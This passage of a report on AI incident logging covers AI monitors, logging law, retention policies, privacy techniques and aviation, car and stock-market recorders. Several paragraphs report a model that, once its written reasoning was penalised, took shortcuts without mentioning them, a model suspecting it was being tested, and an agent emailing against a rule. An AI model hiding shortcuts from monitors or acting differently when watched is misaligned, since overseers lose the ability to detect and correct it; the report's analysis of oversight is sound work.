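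Automated monitors now often include AI models. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that frontier companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor models in test environments, because there is too much data for people to read. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the agencies' guidance warns against relying on AI systems alone. A complete log makes that advice easier to follow, because people can check a random sample of the entries that the AI monitor passed as harmless.

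### The model's own explanation

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers can log it, but this text may not accurately record why the model did what it did. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI Safety Institute, lists "unobservable decision rationales" among the problems that existing incident response frameworks don't handle adequately. It also warns that an organisation that can't establish how far an incident reached may suspend far more of its systems than necessary.

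Logged reasoning helps with this problem but doesn't solve it, because the model writes the reasoning, and training can change what a model writes without changing what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. An investigator who searched only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement and missed many of the shortcuts the model was still taking.

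In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a pre-release version of an Anthropic model considered in nearly every case that it might be in an alignment test. Test logs may therefore be a poor guide to how a model reasons when it believes its actions are real.

Investigators can treat logged reasoning much like a statement from a witness with an interest in the case. If the payment agent had written "the drafts folder is down, so I will send these directly" before entry 7, that admission would be good evidence that the failed save led to the emails. Silence is much weaker evidence, because an agent that wrote nothing about the rule against sending might have overlooked it or ignored it. Where the reasoning conflicts with the tool calls, as the final message does in the invented log, investigators should rely on the record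 of the tool calls, provided a separate system made it.

### Legal duties to keep logs

The EU AI Act has the most explicit logging rules, but they cover only systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and policing. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it in use. Article 19 requires providers to keep any logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. Article 26 puts a similar duty on deployers.

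These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending regulation has postponed them. According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, they will apply to standalone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027, and to AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, from August 2028. *AI Act* (European Parliament Research, 2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, also says the Act will take full effect in 2028.

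The Act mostly sets out what logs are for and leaves their contents open. Its only detailed list covers systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. For other systems, technical standards will have to supply the detail. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have drafted a standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970.

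Keeping logs for the legal minimum of six months may not be enough. Anthropic discovered one break-in from January 2026 only in August, more than six months later. A company that deleted its logs after six months would have had no logs from the break-in left to examine. But keeping logs longer increases the privacy risk to the people in them.

A general-purpose agent that fills in web forms would probably fall outside the high-risk categories. For such agents, the most relevant official text is the voluntary US guidance of October 2026. It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though deployers may also use it. Two of its ten practices are to "Collect, Retain, and Analyze Evidence" and to validate and secure the monitors. Governments had already given broader advice to organisations that adopt agents. McMurrough, a lawyer at Covington, summarises that advice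 as keeping detailed logs of the agents' decisions and actions.

State laws in California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers to report certain safety incidents, but *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that the laws don't specify what evidence developers must keep. Illinois also requires an annual independent audit, and its auditors may have to work with whatever records the developers chose to save.

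## Keeping logs useful while protecting the people in them

A log detailed enough for an outsider to reconstruct what an AI system did can also reveal what its users typed. Investigators want whole conversations, linked to accounts and kept for months or years, because nobody knows in advance which ones will matter. But the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need for a stated purpose, and to stop storing it in identifiable form once that purpose no longer requires it. Sidhu and colleagues list balancing full user data against privacy as an open problem in incident monitoring.

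The conflict between keeping logs and protecting privacy mainly concerns customers' logs. The Philadelphia murder tip, by contrast, came from Anthropic's own test, which involved no customer. A company can keep records of such tests for years with little risk to privacy, although the web pages an agent visits may contain personal data.

### Four kinds of protection

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot about the side effects of an HIV drug. Confidentiality means only people with permission can read her conversation. Anonymity means nobody can connect it to her. Minimisation means the company stores less of it, or stores it for less time. Access control means the company sets rules for who may open the record and for what reason, and logs each time someone does.

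A company can make a log confidential, anonymous or minimal without making it all three. A locked database of full transcripts is confidential but not anonymous. A published count of questions about HIV drugs may be anonymous even though anyone can read it. A log that holds only the time and a user's account number is minimal but still identifies the user. Encryption may keep hackers from reading a transcript without stopping a curious employee who has the key.

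### Why removing names is not enough

In August 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users, replacing each name with a number. Within days, reporters from The New York Times identified user 4417749 as Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, Georgia. She had searched for landscapers in her town and for people who shared her surname.

Ordinary facts can identify people in combination. In a town of 100,000, about 600 people might share a given age and sex. If one person in a thousand has a certain disease, a record that gives the town, age, sex and disease will often fit only one resident. Conversations with chatbots contain many such details.

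Software that removes personal details often leaves some behind. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026, *CLIOPATRA*) instructed language models to summarise 100 invented medical chats and leave out identifying information. Claude Haiku 3's summaries still revealed the person's age in 22% of cases, gender in 53% and disease in 49%.

Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) adopts a stricter standard from draft European guidelines, made up of three tests, all of which the AOL file failed. Under this standard, data are anonymous if nobody can use them to single out one person, link a record to information about the same person elsewhere, or infer anything specific about an individual.

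Pseudonymisation, which replaces names with random numbers, is still worthwhile because it lets an investigator follow one account across several sessions without learning whose it is. But the GDPR treats pseudonymised records as personal data, and Sidhu and colleagues cite attacks that recovered sensitive information from both pseudonymised and aggregated data.

### Short retention with longer holds

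The simplest protection is to delete most logs quickly and keep the suspicious ones longer. The two largest US developers that publish detailed rules both keep logs for about a month by default. The table draws on Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, Anthropic's consumer terms and OpenAI's rules for business customers who use its programming interface (API).

| Service | Usual period | Main exceptions |
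|---|---|---|
| Anthropic API | 30 days | Up to 2 years for flagged chats, 7 years for the safety scores attached to them, 5 years for feedback |
| Claude for consumers | 5 years if the user allows training, otherwise 30 days | 5 years for feedback |
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days for abuse-monitoring logs | Longer if the law requires it or to protect OpenAI's services or other people |
| OpenAI API with zero data retention | None for prompts and answers | Images flagged as possible child sexual abuse, and data that some features need to work |

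This arrangement protects most users well, since an intruder who breaks in today cannot steal a conversation that the company deleted last year. But a hold preserves only what a classifier flagged, so after a month the company has lost its records of incidents the classifier missed. This makes it harder to investigate those incidents, which outsiders tend to report late.

A company that deletes old logs could preserve some evidence by keeping a small random sample of unflagged conversations for a year. The sample would show roughly how often the monitors miss something, though it would rarely contain the conversation an investigator wants. Keeping tool calls longer than the surrounding conversation would also help, because a record such as "sent an email at 9:02" reveals less about a user than the messages that led to it.

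A company can delete conversations without breaking a tamper-evident log. If the log's Merkle tree contains only a hash of each conversation combined with a random number, so that nobody can recover the text by guessing, the company can delete the text and the random number and leave the hash in place.

### Zero retention and its limits

Banks, hospitals and law firms often want a developer to store nothing. Under a zero-retention contract, the developer processes a prompt, returns the answer and discards both. Its safety software can check each exchange as it happens but cannot compare it with earlier ones.

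That became a problem as models grew more capable. OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, described the difficulty to reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). A user might ask about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Either conversation could be innocent, but together they could be preparation for a cyberattack.

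Anthropic ended zero retention for its most capable models from June 9, 2026. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* set a 30-day retention period, including for customers with zero-retention arrangements. Staff cannot read the stored text by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can open it in certain cases, such as when software flags possible harm. A log that the reviewers cannot alter records each access. Anthropic expected the decision to be unpopular, and many regulated businesses found it difficult to accept.

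In August OpenAI previewed an alternative called Private Safety Processing. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the customer's conversations stay on infrastructure the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. Software looks for patterns across the conversations. OpenAI sees the category and severity of an alert but not the text, and the customer can choose to share more to appeal.

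Anthropic announced a similar system the following month, The Stack reported. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which customers can store the logs in their own cloud accounts while Anthropic's software examines a rolling window of traffic and sends alerts to the customer's staff. Anthropic restored zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 for eligible customers until the new system was ready.

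Both designs work well for stolen passwords and misbehaving agents, where the customer is a victim and wants to investigate. They work less well if the customer is responsible, because an alert sent only to the customer might reach the culprit. OpenAI's version has an advantage here because the developer also gets a signal. In either version, an outsider harmed by a customer's agent would have to get the full record from that customer.

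The contracts also allow exceptions. OpenAI can make particular models ineligible for zero retention for particular customers after giving them written notice. It may then store their conversations encrypted, with no human review unless the law requires it. If it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, it may instead keep the conversations that its classifiers flag and let staff read them. According to an older Anthropic page, the company kept its safety classifiers' results even under zero retention, so a developer can still hold information about conversations whose text it does not keep.

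### Automated summaries

If the question is how people use a system, and not what one person did, nobody needs to read individual conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a tool that Anthropic built for this purpose. It works in five steps:

1. A model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wanted, leaving out private details.
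2. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups similar answers.
3. The software drops any group with too few conversations or accounts.
4. Another model reads a sample of answers from each remaining group and writes a title and short description, again without private details.
5. A model checks the descriptions and removes any group whose description contains private information.

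Analysts see the descriptions and the size of each group. Clio sorted 19,476 invented chats with known topics into broad categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. A check of its output on 5,000 real conversations found no group that exposed private information. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

Clio can find abuse that no single conversation reveals. It found a coordinated spam operation in which many accounts asked for search keywords on the same topic, although no conversation broke the rules by itself. It also exposed errors in Anthropic's safety classifiers, which had flagged harmless Dungeons & Dragons character statistics and often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

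For this safety work, however, Anthropic turns off two of the protections by keeping small groups and skipping the final privacy check. It also lets a few authorised staff trace results to accounts. The public studies and the investigations use the same tool with very different levels of privacy, so evidence that one is safe is only weak evidence that the other is.

Summaries also hide mistakes. Anthropic renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and in 2026 let teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR each study about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic found that errors caused by badly worded questions were hard to catch because no one could read the conversations. A question that asks a model to name a problem in every conversation will lead it to report problems where there are none. In the Oxford study, Anthropic removed all the answers to one question because it suspected the wording had made them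 misleading. An investigator should therefore treat a worrying cluster as a reason to look at the underlying records, if they still exist.

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse and cannot prove that a behaviour is absent.

### Attacks on summaries

Before publishing the 2026 results, Anthropic gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from them. The researchers identified nobody, but they linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size in response.

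Annamalai and colleagues tested a more aggressive attacker on a local copy of Clio. They mixed invented medical chats with 1,000 real conversations from a public collection. The attacker knew the age, gender and one symptom of the person behind a chat, could add conversations to the collection, and saw the published summaries. When the copy used Qwen models, the attacker made a confident guess at the disease for 65% of the chats and was nearly always right. It did so for 17% with Claude models, and every guess was right.

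The attack succeeded much less often as the collection of conversations grew. Against Claude models, an attacker who knew five symptoms succeeded in 26% of cases with 1,000 conversations, 8% with 10,000 and 2% with 100,000. But Clio's final check approved all 163 summaries from which the attacker had confidently extracted a disease, and gave more than half of them its highest privacy rating.

Anthropic considers planted conversations an impractical threat because it reveals the sampling period only after a study and samples at random from an enormous number of conversations. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance, and that the Imperial audit did not rule out their attack.

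Random sampling gives more protection than the experiments suggest, because the test collection always included the target's chat. If a study used one conversation in a thousand, it would miss a particular chat 99.9% of the time, and the attacker would have to plant about a thousand times as many conversations. Stealing a chosen person's secret from Anthropic's published data therefore looks difficult. But the summaries don't guarantee privacy, and someone who discusses an illness in hundreds of chats is more exposed than someone who mentions it once.

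### Differential privacy

Differential privacy does give a guarantee. It adds random noise to a result so that the result looks almost the same whether or not any one record is in the data. Formally, a method *M* satisfies it at level *ε* (epsilon) if, for any two data sets *x* and *x*′ that differ by one record, and any set of possible results *E*,

Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ *e*^*ε* · Pr[*M*(*x*′) ∈ *E*].

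A smaller *ε* means more privacy. Many practical systems also allow a tiny probability, called *δ*, that the limit fails.

Suppose a company wants to publish how many people asked its chatbot about a certain poison last month. It counts each person at most once, so adding or removing somebody changes the total by no more than 1. The Laplace mechanism adds a random number *z* to the total, drawn with probability density

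*f*(*z*) = (1/2*b*) *e*^(−|*z*|/*b*), where *b* = 1/*ε*.

Values of *z* near zero are the most likely, and the probability falls equally on both sides. If the true total changes by 1, the density at any published number changes by a factor of at most *e*^(1/*b*), which is *e*^*ε*, so the mechanism meets the definition.

With *ε* = 0.5, *b* is 2 and the noise has a standard deviation of √2 × 2, or about 2.8. The factor *e*^0.5 is about 1.65, so someone who thought there was a 50% chance that a particular person was in the count could become at most 62% sure after seeing the result.

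If 1,000 people asked about the poison, the published figure will be within 10 of the truth more than 99% of the time. If two people asked, the figure will be zero or less about 18% of the time, and if nobody asked, it will be 2 or more about 18% of the time. The company could easily see a rise from 1,000 to 1,100, but it couldn't reliably tell whether two people had asked or none.

This loss is unavoidable, because a result that barely depends on any one record cannot reveal an incident that appears in only one record. Differentially private statistics can show whether a kind of misuse is becoming more common, but a safety team looking for the one user who is building a weapon needs other data.

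Repeated publication weakens the guarantee because the *ε* values add up. Ten weekly counts at 0.5 could have a combined *ε* of 5 for someone who appears in all of them. The factor is then 148, and the observer who began at 50% could end up more than 99% sure. The guarantee is also weaker for people who contribute many records. If one user could add 20 conversations to a count, protecting that user equally well would take 20 times as much noise, with a standard deviation of about 57.

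### Differential privacy for conversations

Descriptions of conversations are harder to protect than counts. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents a Google system that combines differential privacy with a simplified version of Clio. The system adds noise when it chooses groups of conversations and when it counts their sizes. A model then picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list, and the system adds noise to the keyword totals. The model that writes the final description receives only the top keywords, so the privacy guarantee doesn't depend on any model recognising private information.

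Urania's summaries lose much of the detail. A version without noise covered 91% of the topics that ordinary summaries found. Urania covered 72% at its loosest privacy setting and 8% at its strictest, while the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. Adding up the *ε* values for all the steps gives roughly 17 for the loosest setting and 5 for the strictest. Even at the strictest setting, the worst-case limit is as weak as that of the ten weekly counts. The guarantee also applies to each conversation rather than each person, so people who have many conversations get less protection.

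The remaining summaries may be as good as ordinary ones. An AI judge preferred Urania's summaries over the ordinary ones in 62% to 70% of comparisons, but it gave both kinds an average score below 1.4 out of 5 when it scored them separately.

Urania resisted Annamalai and colleagues' attack better than Clio did. At an *ε* of 25, which is too high to guarantee much privacy in theory, only 15% to 51% of the attacker's confident guesses about Urania were right, depending on the model. In the same test, all of the confident guesses about Clio were right. At an *ε* of 50, the range for Urania rose to 58% to 100%.

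Google has since used Urania on real data. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM image generation and editing?* (2026) applies it to the text prompts that people give Google's image tools. Viral trends suit differential privacy because they involve many people by definition. Most existing systems still don't offer differential privacy throughout, so *SHIP* (2026), which proposes a newer method, leaves them out of its comparison.

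### Secure hardware

Differential privacy protects what a company publishes, but the company still holds the raw conversations. Secure hardware can keep them from the company's own staff. Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for a phone. The user's device uses attestation to make sure only publicly listed software can read each request, and the servers discard the request after answering. Apple gave the servers no remote login and no general-purpose logging, so its administrators have no ordinary way to see the requests. Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp and Google's Private AI Compute, both announced in 2025, follow similar principles.

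These systems protect users by keeping almost no records that investigators could use. If a user later says that the assistant gave dangerous advice, the company has no copy of the exchange, and the only record may be on the user's device.

A developer could instead run its safety checks inside the protected hardware. The software would read the conversations and output only alerts. In the 2026 talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, argues that such methods can support strong safeguards without routine human access, and that outsiders could audit them more easily than a written policy. Tetali also lists unsolved problems, including appeals, incidents and software updates.

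Classifier mistakes are harder to correct when the developer's staff can't read conversations. If a classifier wrongly flags a toxicologist for planning a poisoning, staff can't review the conversation on appeal unless the toxicologist shares it. It is also hard to find out why a classifier missed a real attack. Updates are another risk because anyone who can change the approved software could make it copy out all the data, so somebody independent has to inspect each version.

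*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* argues that anyone who sends private data to an AI service deserves a clear answer about where the company stores the data, for how long, and what it does with them. Customers also need to know which of those commitments the hardware enforces and which depend only on the company's word.

### Keys split between several parties

Another option is to keep full conversations but encrypt them so that no one person or organisation can open them alone. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split the key in 1979. Suppose the key is the number 7 and any two of three parties should be able to recover it. The key is hidden in a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7 and has a random slope, say 4. Each party gets one point on the line: (1, 11), (2, 15) or (3, 19). The first two parties can see that the line rises by 4 between their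 points, so it crosses the axis at 11 − 4 = 7. A party acting alone has only one point, and a line can be drawn from that point to any possible key. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic that prevents a single point from helping to narrow down the key.

For an AI log, the three parties might be the developer, an outside auditor and a body that represents users. An employee could not browse the log, and a thief would have to break into two organisations. The log should use a different key for each conversation, so that opening one does not open the others.

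Split keys work best when investigators already know which conversation they need, because they can't search the encrypted archive for unknown incidents. An urgent case may have to wait for a second party to respond. Live monitoring must happen before encryption. Any two parties can defeat the protection by colluding, and the evidence can't be recovered if two lose their shares.

The internet's address system has long used this method. Seven people around the world hold shares of a key that protects the backup of its master signing key, and recovery requires five of them. Frontier developers do not appear to have adopted anything like it for users' conversations. OpenAI's and Anthropic's new systems separate storage from detection, but the customer can open the logs without anyone else's help.

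### When a court wants the log

All these arrangements depend on the company being able to decide what happens to its records. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, and its lawyers wanted evidence of what ChatGPT had told users. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete. *OpenAI Retention And Safety Pressures* (2026) notes that the order covered conversations users had deleted, and that OpenAI objected that indefinite storage created privacy and security risks.

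The order stopped applying to new conversations on September 26, 2025, but OpenAI had to keep what it had already saved. In November, Judge Wang ordered the company to give the news organisations' lawyers a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld that order in January 2026.

The users in the sample were not parties to the case, and most had probably never asked about a newspaper article. The AOL searches suggest that removing identifying details would not be enough to keep these users anonymous, so much of their protection came from a court order limiting who could see the conversations and how the conversations could be used.

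A company's promise to use its logs only for safety doesn't bind a court. US law restricts what courts can do with cockpit voice recordings, but AI conversations have no comparable protection. The preservation order against OpenAI did not cover business customers with zero retention, because OpenAI had never stored their conversations. Encryption is a weaker defence than not storing conversations, because a court can order whoever holds the keys to decrypt the logs.

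No single method serves both a trend report and an investigation of one person's conversation, so a developer will probably need several.

| Purpose | Suitable method | Cost to an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate events that come to light quickly | Full logs, deleted after a short period | No record of events discovered later |
| Follow up suspicious activity | Longer holds on flagged conversations | No record of what the monitors missed |
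| Discover unexpected patterns of use | Automated summaries | Single events disappear, and errors are hard to check |
| Publish trends | Differential privacy | Small counts become unreliable |
| Screen highly sensitive conversations | Secure hardware or customer-held logs | The developer can't read the evidence |
| Open a known conversation in a serious case | Split keys | Delay, and no searching for unknown cases |

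## How aviation, road vehicles and stock markets limit access to their records

A US court can order a company to hand over millions of chatbot conversations, as one did with OpenAI, but it has much less freedom to order the release of cockpit voice recordings. Aviation, road vehicles and stock markets differ in how they keep records, and just as much in who may read them. Airliners and cars carry recorders that overwrite old data until an accident stops them, while US stock markets send a record of every order to one central database, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT).

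| | Cockpit voice recorder | Car event data recorder | Consolidated Audit Trail |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it records | Speech, radio calls and sounds | Speed, braking, seat belts and similar readings | Every step in the life of an order |
| How long | Last 2 hours, or 25 on newer aircraft | A few seconds around a crash | Three years for most data |
| Who holds it | The aircraft's operator, or investigators after an accident | The car's owner or lessee | A contractor working for the exchanges |
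| Who may read it | Investigators, the operator and, within limits, courts | The owner, and others with consent or a legal exception | Regulatory staff at the government agency and the exchanges |
| Main purpose | Finding the causes of accidents | Reconstructing crashes | Market surveillance and enforcement |
| Response to misuse | Discipline for investigators who leak | No penalty in the federal act | Access logs and a ban on non-regulatory use |

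### Cockpits

Airliners have two recorders. The flight data recorder stores readings such as altitude, speed and the position of the controls, and US rules require it to keep the last 25 hours. The voice recorder picks up the pilots' conversation, radio calls, warnings and engine noise. If a crash cuts the power, the voice recorder stops and the audio is preserved. After a less serious event, somebody has to switch it off before it records over the audio.

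In July 2017 an Air Canada jet approaching San Francisco lined up with a taxiway instead of the runway. It came down to 100 feet and flew over two aircraft before climbing away. *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026), a rule from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), reports that the recorder overwrote the audio before the airline's officials learned how serious the event was, so investigators never heard what the crew said during the approach. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US accidents, listed 14 events between 2003 and 2018 in which recorders had overwritten the audio, and has since found at least 14 more.

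The first cockpit voice recorders, in 1966, kept 30 minutes of audio. The NTSB asked for 25-hour recorders in 2018. Europe has required them on large new aircraft since 2021, and the FAA's rule of February 2026 extends the requirement to new US aircraft. Congress has also required airlines to refit their existing aircraft by 2030. For a new aircraft, the longer recorder costs at most about $5,200 more than the old one, so the objections were mostly about privacy. Pilots and their unions feared that employers or prosecutors would use the audio against crews, and that a 25-hour recording would expose earlier flights unrelated to the accident. Some warned that pilots would speak less freely, which could cause accidents.

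The FAA replied that its regulations forbid it to use the recordings to fine pilots or take away their licences, but acknowledged that it has no control over what airlines do with recordings they hold. Airlines can also discipline pilots, so the reply leaves much of the unions' complaint unanswered.

The U.S. Code forbids the NTSB to release cockpit recordings to the public, but requires it to publish the parts of the transcript that it considers relevant to the accident. A litigant can obtain more of the transcript only if the published part is too little for a fair trial and the rest is necessary for one. A court that admits a recording as evidence must keep it under seal. According to the NTSB's *Cockpit Voice Recorder Handbook for Aviation Accident Investigation* (2019), employees who release recordings or transcripts without permission face discipline.

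This secrecy has critics. In January 2000 the NTSB's chairman condemned a television broadcast of cockpit audio from a 1995 American Airlines crash near Cali, Colombia. The Wolk Law Firm's *NTSB Chairman Fails to Understand Why Privacy ... Deters Safety* argued that the public should hear such tapes because this one revealed serious errors by the crew. But a published transcript can reveal the same errors without broadcasting the crew's last minutes.

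Airlines also study flights on which nothing went wrong. In flight-data monitoring, software searches the data from these flights for warning signs, such as an approach that was too fast or too steep. US airlines do this voluntarily, usually under an agreement with the pilots' union. The analysts see flights without the pilots' names, and only a "gatekeeper", often a pilot whom the union has chosen, can identify a crew and ask what happened. The FAA has promised not to use the data to punish airlines or pilots, except for criminal or deliberate acts. An airline can therefore discover that many crews struggle with a particular runway before there is a crash. Confidential reports from pilots can then provide explanations that are missing from the data.

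### Cars

The National Law Review's *Driver Privacy Act of 2015 Addresses Privacy Concerns* (2016) explains that a car's event data recorder runs all the time but stores data only after a major event such as a crash or an airbag deployment. It doesn't record sound or video. The usual US standard has been five seconds of data before the crash, with two readings a second. A car going 60 miles an hour covers 440 feet in that time. The data is enough to show whether the driver braked, but perhaps not why the car was in the wrong lane. In 2015 Congress told the road safety regulator to study how long recorders should capture data and then set a suitable period. In December 2024 the regulator adopted a standard of 20 seconds, with ten readings a second.

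The same law, the U.S. Congress' *Fixing America's Surface Transportation Act* (2015), contains the Driver Privacy Act. It makes the data the property of the car's owner or lessee. EPIC's *Senate Committee Approves Modest Driver Privacy Bill* (2015) lists the five ways for anyone else to get the data, all of which survived into the final act:

- a court or administrative order
- the consent of an owner or lessee
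- a federal safety investigation, with personal information removed
- an emergency medical response to a crash
- traffic safety research, with personal information removed.

Consent is less of a barrier than it seems. Hirst Applegate, a Wyoming law firm, points out that the act requires permission from "an owner", who need not have owned the car when it crashed. An insurer that pays for a wrecked car and takes ownership of it could therefore give itself permission to read the data.

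The act also covers only data that the event recorder retains, so it offers little protection when a car sends the same information elsewhere. Many newer cars send information about every trip to the manufacturer. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission accused General Motors of selling data on drivers' locations and hard braking without proper consent, some of which had reached insurers.

### The stock market's central record

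On May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones share index fell by about 9% at its lowest point and recovered much of the loss within minutes. Regulators took almost five months to publish a full account of this "flash crash". Exchanges and brokers kept separate records, and combining them was slow and prone to error. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, proposed a single audit trail 20 days after the crash. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), the broader reason was that trading had become fast, electronic and scattered across many venues. The exchanges did not finish the system until July 2024.

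Exchanges and brokers must report each day's events by 8 a.m. on the next trading day. The database then links all the events for each order, from the customer's request through each broker and exchange to its execution or cancellation. This helps regulators catch "spoofing", in which a trader places orders and cancels them to mislead others about demand. An older system that the SEC still uses covers only completed trades, so it misses the cancelled orders that reveal spoofing. Regulators get the corrected, linked data six days after the trade, so they can use it to explain a crash but not to stop it.

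The system's costs grew far beyond the plan. In 2016 the SEC expected it to cost about $55.8 million a year and handle 14.6 trillion records. It took in 154 trillion events in 2024, and the first budget for 2025 was $248 million. Dividing that budget by the 2024 volume gives about $1.60 per million events, less than half the $3.80 in the original estimates, so the growth in volume more than explains the overrun. The SEC has since allowed slower processing and cheaper storage, and let the exchanges delete most data after three years and some options quotes after six months. The budget for 2026 is $156 million.

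Investors' personal data caused a separate dispute. The original plan included names, addresses, dates of birth and social security numbers. *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (Randall, 2026) reports that the American Securities Association, a trade group, called the system "a honeypot of sensitive investor information". The SEC dropped social security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers in 2020, and American investors' names and addresses in 2025. In January 2026 it made these changes permanent and let the exchanges erase the personal data they had already collected.

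Each customer still has a coded identifier, so regulators can follow one person's trades across several brokers without knowing who that person is. To get the name, they have to ask a broker, which normally has ten business days to answer. This is slower and less convenient, but investigators can still do their work.

Regulators may use the data for surveillance and enforcement. Companies may not use other firms' data commercially, and private litigants can't have access to it. The database requires secure logins and records who uses it. Even so, the SEC asked the public in April 2026 how to stop "a bad actor" on its own staff or at an exchange from using the system to watch someone out of personal or political hostility.

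On November 20, 2026, the SEC proposed taking over the Consolidated Audit Trail from the exchanges and paying for it with money from Congress. Umesh (2026) reports in *SEC moves to reshape Consolidated Audit Trail funding and oversight* that firms would keep submitting substantially the same data. Comments are due by January 25, 2027, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). In *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT*, SEC chairman Atkins (2026) expected the transition to last until late 2027.

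### Choosing a recorder for an AI agent

An agent's log could work like a cockpit recorder, keeping everything in detail and overwriting it after a fixed period unless somebody stops it. That would suit an agent that wipes a company's database, because the company would notice almost at once, but it would work badly for events discovered late. A 30-day loop would have lost the records of both the Philadelphia murder tip and the January break-in that Anthropic discovered in August, while a one-year loop would have saved them. Aviation dealt with late discovery by lengthening the loop, and AI companies could do the same for tests that involve no customer data.

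A car's recorder is easier to trigger than an agent's, because a motion sensor can easily distinguish a crash from ordinary driving. An agent's harmful action may look the same as a harmless one. The hypothetical late-payment agent, for example, set off no alarm when it sent its emails. A blocked action or a customer's complaint could trigger preservation of the record, but either would miss some events. Saving only a short window is also riskier for agents. Somebody gave the payment agent permission to send email, perhaps weeks before it did so, and a record of its last few actions would leave out that part of the cause.

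The stock market's design fits agents better in one respect, because it follows an order from company to company. Linked identifiers could do the same for a task that one company's agent passes to another's. The central record would need only the time, the agent, the type of action and a hash of the content. The companies could keep the content and hand it over only when an investigator had grounds to ask for it, much as brokers now keep their customers' names. Their clocks would also have to agree, or nobody could tell which of two events came first. For the same reason, the SEC's proposal would require most trading clocks to stay within 50 milliseconds of official time.

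Whether such a record should also be used for enforcement depends on how easily people can keep things out of it. A trader can't place an order without creating a record, so the threat of a fine doesn't make the audit trail any less complete, whereas pilots who fear punishment can say less in the cockpit. An agent's tool calls are like orders if they all have to pass through a monitored gateway. Its written reasoning is more like cockpit conversation, because a company that expected fines for what the reasoning revealed could train the model not to write such things down. Google's accidental penalty on a model's written reasoning had a similar effect. Regulators could reasonably use the record of actions for enforcement and restrict the reasoning to safety investigations.

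### Why private conversations are harder

None of the three designs transfers well to private chatbot conversations. Pilots know they are being recorded at work, where passengers' lives depend on them, whereas chatbot users may be at home asking about an illness or a divorce. The stock market could remove names because a trade consists of a few standard fields. But the content of a conversation can identify its author, as the content of AOL searches did, so a central store of conversations would be dangerous even without names.

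Harm from an AI system may also occur without an obvious event like a crash. Someone who follows bad advice about a drug could fall ill months later and never connect the two. A chatbot might encourage a person's delusions over many weeks without any single message triggering an alert. A developer that deletes conversations after 30 days would often have no record left when a relative asked what had happened. Developers could give users a button to preserve a conversation, but many users would not know they needed it.

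A rule modeled on the Driver Privacy Act would make the conversation the user's property. This would help users who were harmed and wanted to show an investigator what the chatbot told them. It would help less when the user had harmed somebody else, because an outsider would then need a court order. Consent could also become a formality. The act lets car owners consent by agreeing to a subscription that describes how the data will be used, and a chatbot company could put a similar clause in its terms of service.

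Aviation's limits on courts' access to records are easier to copy. A similar law for chatbots could let a litigant see particular conversations only after a judge found them necessary for a fair trial, and could require the judge to keep them under seal afterwards. The New York Times might still have obtained its sample of ChatGPT conversations, because it needed evidence of what the system had reproduced. But a statute would have protected the users whose conversations were in the sample, not just an order in that one case.

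A gatekeeper could work too, if software looked for harmful patterns and only a representative of the users could identify the person behind a conversation. Splitting the encryption key would enforce this arrangement technically. But airline pilots have gatekeepers because their unions negotiated for them, and chatbot users have no union.

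## What counts as an incident, a near miss or a hazard

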